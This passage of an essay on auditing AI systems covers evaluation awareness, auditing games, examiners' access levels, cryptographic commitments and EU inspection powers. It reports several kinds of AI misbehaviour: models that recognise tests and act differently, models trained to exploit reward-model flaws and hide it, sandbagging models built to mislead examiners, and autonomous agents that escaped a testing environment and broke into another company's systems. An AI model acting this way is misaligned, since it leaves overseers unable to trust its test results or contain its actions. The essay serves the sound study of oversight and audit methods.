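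*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, found that recognising a test and behaving differently in it can diverge substantially, so a high AUROC alone doesn't show that a model's test results are wrong. Experiments cited by Li and colleagues give more direct evidence that recognition can affect behaviour. When researchers strengthened or suppressed the internal patterns associated with recognising a test, safety-relevant behaviour changed.

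A model that detects signs of a test might behave better because somebody may be watching, or worse because nobody can be hurt in an invented situation. In the second case, the test would make the model look more dangerous than it is.

Developers now report on this problem in their system cards, the documents they publish about a new model and its tests. According to the card for Claude Haiku 4.5, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes on his blog, Anthropic tested whether the model would commit serious crimes such as blackmail in extreme situations, but decided not to publish the full results because the model often said it was in a test. The tests were many variants of only three basic scenarios, and Anthropic assumed that the model also recognised the tests in which it did not say so. The large number of variants therefore did not make the results reliable.

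The cards from 2026 describe no general improvement. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic found internal signs that the model suspected a test in about 29% of the transcripts from its main behavioural tests. In June, Anthropic described such awareness in Claude Mythos 5 as "significant, and not always verbalized", and its card for Claude Sonnet 5 reported that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. In September, OpenAI acknowledged in the card for GPT-6 Astra that awareness of being tested limits what its alignment tests can show about the model's behaviour elsewhere. OpenAI also began monitoring the model for misconduct whenever outside customers use it with tools.

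These figures are hard to compare because the companies measure different things on different tests. The statements are still useful evidence, since a developer has little to gain from casting doubt on its own favourable results.

### Cheating by an operator and unintended differences

People at Volkswagen decided to make the cars behave differently in a test, and a court could convict them for it. A language model can learn to tell tests from real use without anyone deciding that it should. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found that models represent the two differently inside, although developers had not explicitly trained them to do so. Li and colleagues report that one of Anthropic's models mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in its training and in 80% later.

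An examiner who sees only outputs cannot tell the two situations apart, because in both the system does better in tests than in use. West Virginia University's measurements did not show whether the Volkswagens contained illegal software or a badly designed control system, and this became clear only when the engineers confessed. The operator of an AI system could also cheat. For instance, a lender could recognise the regulator's test applications and approve them by hand, in which case the fault might not lie in the network.

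The difference matters for what a forum should do next. Large penalties can deter a company from cheating, but they do not directly change what a model has learned. A developer trying to make a safe model also wants accurate tests, because otherwise it will be misled along with everybody else. In Bovens's terms, it still has to answer for its own conduct, including what it knew about its tests and how it used them. A developer that sees signs of recognition and publishes the clean score without mentioning them has misled the public, even though it did not intend the model to behave differently when tested. Anthropic's decision about Haiku 4.5 was the right response to a result it could not trust, although it left the public without a measurement.

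Some cases fall in between. A developer might repeatedly adjust a model until it does well on a certain set of tests, and so teach it to behave well mainly in situations like those. Nobody would have intended this result, but people would have chosen the procedure, so a forum could ask them whether they checked the model on anything else.

### Unannounced tests

An examiner can hide a test from the operator. The regulator could submit 3,000 applications through the lender's website as a customer would, at different times and from different people, instead of asking the lender to run them. Staff who do not know which applications are tests cannot give them special treatment.

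This is hard to do with loans. The lender checks each applicant's identity and credit history, so the regulator would need volunteers with real records rather than invented people, and it would struggle to find 3,000 of them. If it tested 100 volunteers and found no errors, it could conclude only that the error rate is below about 3%. The regulator also has to keep changing its applications, because once the lender learns what they have in common, it can look for them, as Meta did with search terms.

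Unannounced tests are less useful when the model itself can recognise them. A language model may recognise a test from its content, whether or not the developer knew it was coming, so the examiner has to make the test realistic as well as unexpected.

### Tests drawn from real use

The easiest way to make a test realistic is to take it from real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes past conversations, with protections for users' privacy, and replaces the old model's reply with one from the new model. The company then counts how often the new model misbehaves.

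*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating*, a summary of the research, compares the forecasts for GPT-5.4 with what happened after its release. For kinds of misbehaviour that became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time. Predictions from deliberately difficult prompts were right 54% of the time, which is close to chance. The rate at which the model suspected a test was also much closer to that of real use in the replayed conversations than in ordinary tests. This similarity matters more than the absolute rate, because the second condition requires only that the model treat both kinds of conversation alike. A model that suspects a test in 5% of replayed conversations and 5% of real ones would meet it.

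Replaying conversations is a poor way to find rare failures. If a model does something disastrous once in a million conversations, 100,000 replays have less than a 10% chance of including even one example. Developers therefore still need invented tests of extreme situations, which models may recognise most easily. Old conversations also cannot show how people will use abilities that the old model lacked. Agents' work is especially difficult to replay, because a new model may open a different file or website from the old one, and somebody then has to simulate its contents.

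An outside examiner's main obstacle is that the company holds the conversations and can choose which to hand over. Public collections of conversations partly solve this. According to GMagazine, OpenAI also tried its method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, whose users had agreed to share their chats. Its forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 on OpenAI's own recent data. If an outsider predicted one failure in 10,000 conversations, a 2.44-fold error would mean the true rate was about one in 4,100 or one in 24,000. Such forecasts are too imprecise to check a strict limit but good enough to detect a large increase.

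An examiner can also skip the test and measure ordinary use. Roadside sensors do this for cars by detecting NOx in the air behind them. A project that the ICCT helps to run measured several hundred thousand vehicles each in London and Paris, and no car could change its behaviour for the sensor without also changing it in ordinary driving. A single reading captures only a moment of driving, but the average over many cars of one model is informative. The method works only for harm that an outsider can detect, which rules out cases such as a lender wrongly refusing a loan.

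An examiner who can measure failures in both tests and real use can compare them to check for recognition. Suppose a developer finds no failures in 3,000 tests, and an examiner then finds 12 in 3,000 randomly chosen real conversations of the same kind. If the model were equally likely to fail in both, each of the 12 failures would have been as likely to occur in a test as in real use. The chance that all 12 would occur in real use is 1 in 2¹², or about 1 in 4,100. The examiner would know not to rely on the tests, but would not know whether the model had recognised them or whether they differed from real use in some other way. To investigate further, the examiner could match the conditions of the tests to those of real use, as Degraeuwe and Weiss did with laboratory and road conditions.

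### Data donated by users

Users can also give an examiner the decisions, conversations or advertisements they received. The operator does not know in advance which users will do this, so it can give them special treatment only by treating a great many other users well too. Taiwan's government scans Meta's platforms for fraudulent advertisements and has also set up a portal where people can report those they have seen, which makes it less dependent on a search tool that Meta controls.

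Donated data are real but not a random sample. Suppose the lender decides 10,000 applications and gets 100 of them wrong, an error rate of 1%. People with a grievance are more likely to come forward, so 10 of the 100 (10%) send in their decisions, compared with 198 of the other 9,900 (2%). The regulator would see 10 errors in 208 cases, or nearly 5%. In other cases donated data understate the problem, because people who do not suspect an error have no reason to report one, and victims of a successful scam may be too embarrassed to report it. The regulator also has to check that the documents are genuine, and a donated conversation may contain information about people who never agreed to share it.

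If the regulator confirms the 10 errors and knows that the lender decided 10,000 applications, it can still conclude that the error rate is at least 0.1%, however the other applicants fared. If the lender had claimed a rate below 0.05% based on its own clean tests, the 10 confirmed errors from customers' letters would refute that claim.

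## How much access must an examiner have?

An examiner who can only send queries to a lender's network can't tell from a clean result whether the lender recognised her tests. She might find out if she could also inspect the network's weights, search its training records or retrain a copy. But lenders and AI companies have reasons to refuse outsiders this access, so it matters how much more an examiner could learn from each kind and whether a company can grant it without publishing its system.

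### From queries to training records

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort access into levels by what an examiner can see and do. Applied to the lender, they look like this:

| Level of access | What the examiner can do | What she could establish about the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only ("black box") | Choose inputs and read the outputs | That the network treats people wrongly in cases she has tried |
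| Some internals ("grey box") | Also read certain internal numbers, such as probabilities | How close each refusal was, which can expose a penalty too small to change the answers she saw |
| All internals ("white box") | Also read the weights, calculate the effect of any small change and retrain a copy | Where the worst refusals are likely to be, and whether the network represents a fact such as nationality |
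| Records ("outside the box") | Read the code, training data, documentation and internal test results | Whether the data left out seasonal workers, and what the lender did when its own tests went badly |

Records are separate from internals, and an examiner could have either without the other.

An examiner can find failures by querying a model, but cannot rule out failures on inputs that haven't been tried. Casper and colleagues argue that access to the model's internals can supply some of the missing evidence. Suppose the examiner trains a small program to guess, from the network's internal activity, whether an applicant does seasonal work. If the program guesses no better than chance, the network is probably not treating seasonal workers differently, even in cases nobody has tried. This is not proof, because a better program might still succeed. Internals can also reveal that a model recognizes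 a test even when its output doesn't mention it, as they did for Claude Mythos Preview.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats query access as the minimum for every audit, because queries produce evidence about the actual system and work regardless of its internals. It also says the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, but that claim is too strong if the system or its operator can recognise a test.

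### Four teams and a hidden objective

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether examiners could find an objective that it had deliberately trained into a language model. Developers often train models with a reward model, a program that scores answers, and reward models have flaws that cause them to give some answers high scores for bad reasons. Anthropic trained its model to exploit known flaws and not to reveal that it was doing so. It then gave the model to four teams who did not know the objective.

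The three teams that succeeded had the model's weights and training data, and they used conversations with the model, interpretability tools and searches of the data. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the fourth team, which failed, could only send queries. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes the successes largely to samples of the training data.

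The experiment shows that examiners with enough access can find a hidden objective, but it is weaker evidence that they need that access. Even if access made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the restricted team. The three successful teams also had both the weights and the data, so their success doesn't show which mattered more. A model deliberately trained to have one odd objective may also be easier or harder to examine than a model that went wrong by accident.

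Human teams cannot repeat the exercise once they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh each time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes giving agents the same task in July 2025. A single agent found the objective in only 13% of attempts, and tended to get stuck on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key. One agent used an interpretability tool to guess that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it by talking to the model. However, Anthropic had developed the agents on this same task, so the rates may overstate how well they would do on others.

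### A comparison across 56 models

The largest comparison so far gives less support to internal access. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a preference for Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools and had ten guesses at the behaviour.

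With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0%, more than any tool that used the model's internals. It had a second model write many fragments of plain text, outside the usual conversation format, for the examined model to continue. For example, the agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts with ordinary conversation, 8 with a tool that lists the concepts active inside the model, and 15 with the text-continuation tool.

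Tools that used internals raised the average success rate on the easiest models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but often made the agent do worse on the harder ones. For the hardest group, no tool of any kind improved on conversation by more than about 2 percentage points.

This doesn't contradict the experiment with four teams, because none of the 13 sets of tools let the agent search the training data. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, was also a fairly small model and sometimes failed to draw the right conclusion from useful evidence. A better investigator might learn more from the same internals. Still, an examiner who had to choose might reasonably ask for training records and unrestricted queries before weights. She would still need the company's cooperation, because the best query tools did things that customers can't do in a chat window.

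An examiner's accuracy may depend less on access than on how well the model hides. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), an auditor who read only test transcripts classified all five models correctly, but the bad ones had not been trained to hide. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), opponents had built the models to mislead examiners. Examiners with internal access classified one of five correctly, and two when they could also retrain the models.

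### Which questions need internals

Goyal and colleagues measured how the value of access depends on the question. They trained small networks to act as examiners and varied each examiner's size, how many queries it could make, and how much of the examined model it could see.

Queries were nearly enough to estimate the gap between two groups' average results. More queries typically reduced the error by 4 to 10 percentage points, while access to the model's internals reduced it by only 1 to 3. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's outputs. A regulator who wants to know whether the lender approves fewer seasonal workers should ask for more of its decisions before asking for the model's weights.

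Access to internals helped most with detecting false answers. In this task, the operator sometimes reported the model's real answer to a different input. A lender could do this by answering a regulator's test application with the result for a more convenient applicant. An examiner who saw only yes or no did no better than guessing, an AUROC of 0.5, however many queries it made. Seeing all the internals raised the average to about 0.69. Many layers of internal activity are harder for an operator to fake than a single answer, but 0.69 would still leave a regulator unsure about most individual answers.

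For detecting lies told by large language models, access to one layer of internals provided nearly all the benefit. With 100 transcripts and that layer, examiners scored 0.92, slightly better than with 3,000 transcripts and no internals (0.90). But examiners who scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on averaged 0.67 on new kinds, and more access made them worse on some of these. Laboratory results may therefore be a poor predictor of how much access helps against a deception that nobody has seen before.

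### Sealing a rule in advance

Cryptography can rule out swapped answers altogether. In 2017 a group of American computer scientists and lawyers proposed that organisations fix their decision rules in advance and later prove that they followed them, without revealing the rules. The main tool is a cryptographic commitment, the digital equivalent of a document in a sealed envelope. Outsiders can't read the document, and its owner can't change it after sealing it. The lender would proceed as follows:

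1. Before it takes applications, it seals its rule (2 points for each thousand of income, minus 3 for each month of arrears, with a cut-off of 50) and publishes the commitment.
2. When somebody applies, it also seals her details and the result.
3. It publishes a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces anyone who checks it that the sealed rule, applied to the sealed details, gives the sealed result. The proof reveals nothing else.
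4. If she goes to court, the judge can order the lender to open the envelopes and can check that the contents match the commitments.

To make a simple commitment, the lender adds a long random number to the text of its rule and runs both through a hash function, which turns any file into a short code. Changing one character gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same code. The random number prevents others from guessing the rule. Without it, if the rule consisted of three whole numbers from 0 to 100, a computer could quickly try all of the roughly one million possible rules until one matched the code.

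The proof needs another kind of commitment, one that allows arithmetic on sealed numbers. The refused applicant knows that her income is 28 and that she has 4 months of arrears. She can multiply the sealed 2 by 28, multiply the sealed 3 by 4 and subtract, which gives her a sealed 44 that she can't read. When she subtracts that from the sealed 50, she has a sealed 6. The lender then proves that this last number is greater than zero without revealing it. She now knows that the sealed rule refuses her, but not what the weights are or how far she fell short. (If she could make a dozen more applications, she could still work out a good deal about so simple a rule from the answers.)

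If the lender proves every decision against one commitment, anyone can confirm that it used the same rule for all applicants and chose that rule before knowing who they were. The lender could not give a manager's friend an easier rule, name the wrong version in its log or approve a regulator's test applications by hand. X could use the same method to answer people who doubt that it runs the code it publishes.

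The method can also cover decisions that involve chance. If a language model approves an application in 30 runs out of 100, a lender that wanted to refuse it could rerun the model until the result was a refusal. To prevent this, the lender has to take its random numbers from a source it does not control and prove that it used them.

None of this shows that the rule is fair. The proof is just as valid if the sealed rule takes 10 points from everybody in a poor district, or if the file wrongly records 4 months of arrears instead of 2. It also cannot expose a model that itself detects tests, because the same weights produce the good behaviour in tests and the bad behaviour elsewhere.

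A lender can, however, prove specific properties of a sealed rule, such as that an applicant's result would have been the same if her gender had been different. Somebody first has to decide which properties matter and require the lender to prove them. An authority also has to act if the lender refuses to open an envelope or claims to have lost the key. The authority would then know that the lender had broken its promise, but not what the envelope contained. The 2017 proposal suggests that it could assume the worst about the contents.

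### The cost of proofs for neural networks

Proofs for a network take much more computation than proofs for a formula, because they have to cover every layer of the calculation. In November 2025, *DiFR* called the amount of computation prohibitive for language models. It cited an estimate of about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer (a token is a word or part of a word) from a model with 13 billion parameters. The estimate assumes a separate proof for each token. Since a language model can process a finished text in one pass, a single longer proof could in principle cover the whole answer.

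The figures from 2026 are lower, although the researchers used different equipment and lengths of text:

| Source | Model | Time to make a proof |
|---|---|---|
| *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds |
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) | Three small GPT-2 models, 16 tokens, ordinary processors | 104 to 526 seconds |
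| *zkLLMPoT* (2026) | Models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters, 512 tokens | 16 to 131 seconds |

Checking a proof is much quicker than producing one. The Llama-2 proof took 2.4 seconds to check, so an applicant would not need special equipment. In the *zkLLMPoT* measurements, the proof for a model 104 times larger took only about 8 times as long to produce.

If the lender used a 13-billion-parameter model that read a 512-token application and answered with one word, each proof would take 131 seconds. Proofs for 100,000 applications a year would take about 150 days of computing, so one machine could produce them all. The lender's own network of 5 million weights is far smaller than any model in the table. But the leading commercial models are probably many times larger than 13 billion parameters, and they often write thousands of tokens before they answer, so proving everything they do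 still looks impractical.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a protocol that takes milliseconds and needs less computation than proving the whole calculation in secret. The operator reveals the activity and weights along a path through the network, so each check exposes a little of the model and covers only part of the calculation. This might be enough for an operator that expects frequent checks and stands to lose a lot if it fails one.

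### Powers of inspection

European law already lets authorities demand access, so they don't have to wait for cryptography. Under the AI Act, national authorities can see a high-risk system's documentation and the data its supplier used for training and testing. They can demand source code only if they need it to check the Act's requirements and tests and documents have proved insufficient. Those requirements don't apply to credit scoring until December 2027, so authorities have little to check in that area before then.

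The European Commission supervises general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It may do this when a company's documents don't show whether the company complies, or to investigate risks on a European scale. If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect in August 2026.

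The Digital Services Act gives the Commission similar powers over platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission can inspect their premises, order access to their databases and algorithms, and require them to explain how they design and test their recommendation systems. These platforms must also pay for an independent audit every year and give approved researchers data for studying systemic risks. In January 2025 the Commission ordered X to preserve internal documents about changes to its recommendation algorithms for the rest of the year, which helps examiners study a system that keeps changing.

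European rules are less definite about private evaluators. A code of practice for general-purpose models calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes matching access to the stakes. Queries and basic information might be enough for a minor update, while full access to internals and comprehensive records would suit a model whose release depends on the result. The paper also counts time as part of access. Two outside evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while some evaluations last more than 20 working days.

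The United States has no comparable general power. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from late 2026, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The Massachusetts senate passed a requirement for independent tests of the most capable models in July. It was still stuck in negotiations with the house in December, according to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026).

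### Leaks and cost

Companies object that examiners could leak valuable models, or private data about people in the training records. Casper and colleagues reply that an examiner can use a model's internals without taking a copy. She might write a program that analyses the weights, test it on a mock model and send it to the company, which would run it on the real model and return only the results. Someone can still reconstruct the weights by choosing cleverly which results to request, so the company would need a way to object to particular requests, and a third party would have to settle disputes.

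If an examiner needs more freedom, she can work in a secure room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities on similar terms. Contracts and penalties can deter leaks, as they do for financial auditors. Casper and colleagues add that a company's own employees may pose a greater risk of leaks, since rivals regularly try to hire them. The danger of leaks seems to justify controlling access but not refusing it.

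The objection about cost is partly about staff, because somebody at the company has to set up secure access, answer questions and supervise visits. Charnock and colleagues suggest having one employee coordinate each visit and using standard terms, so that the parties don't negotiate every visit from scratch. The results of Goyal and colleagues suggest that an examiner can also save money by asking only for the access her question requires. For example, she doesn't need to spend three hours tracing one decision through a language model to find out how often it refuses seasonal workers.

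### Dependence on the examined company

An examiner who works inside a company may see only what the company wants her to see. Goyal and colleagues describe what happened in 2026 after autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

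Even an examiner who only queries a model must trust the company to keep providing the same one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that providers sometimes update a model in the middle of an evaluation, or substitute a weaker version when their computers are overloaded, without telling the evaluator. A cryptographic commitment to the model's weights, with a proof that each answer came from those weights, would expose such a substitution.

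In September 2026 the leading AI companies promised outside evaluators access like that of employees. More than 100 researchers and others responded with conditions in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to control what they publish, to have no other significant business with the companies and to accept no payment that depends on their findings. They also want each company to admit several organisations, so that readers can see where evaluators disagree. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomes the promise but warns that it may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore the findings.

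These conditions would make an evaluator less dependent, but a company that has only promised access can withdraw it after an unwelcome report. An authority with a legal right of access doesn't have that problem, although it still relies on the company to show it where to look. It can reduce that reliance by comparing what it finds inside with decisions it has collected from users.

### What the public can check

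When only a few approved people may inspect a system, everyone else is excluded, a drawback de Laat accepted when he proposed disclosure to oversight bodies only. Examiners can partly make up for this by publishing a great deal about their work without exposing the system. Casper and colleagues want every audit to state what access the examiner had and which methods they used, because finding no problems in a week of queries is much weaker evidence than finding none in a month with the weights and training data. The AI Evaluator Forum also asks for openness about access, methods and findings.

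Commitments also let members of the public carry out some checks themselves. A refused applicant could confirm that the lender applied its sealed rule to the details it held about her, even if only a regulator had read the rule. She would still have to trust the regulator's judgement that the rule was fair. If the regulator published the properties it required the lender to prove, she could at least dispute whether they were the right ones.
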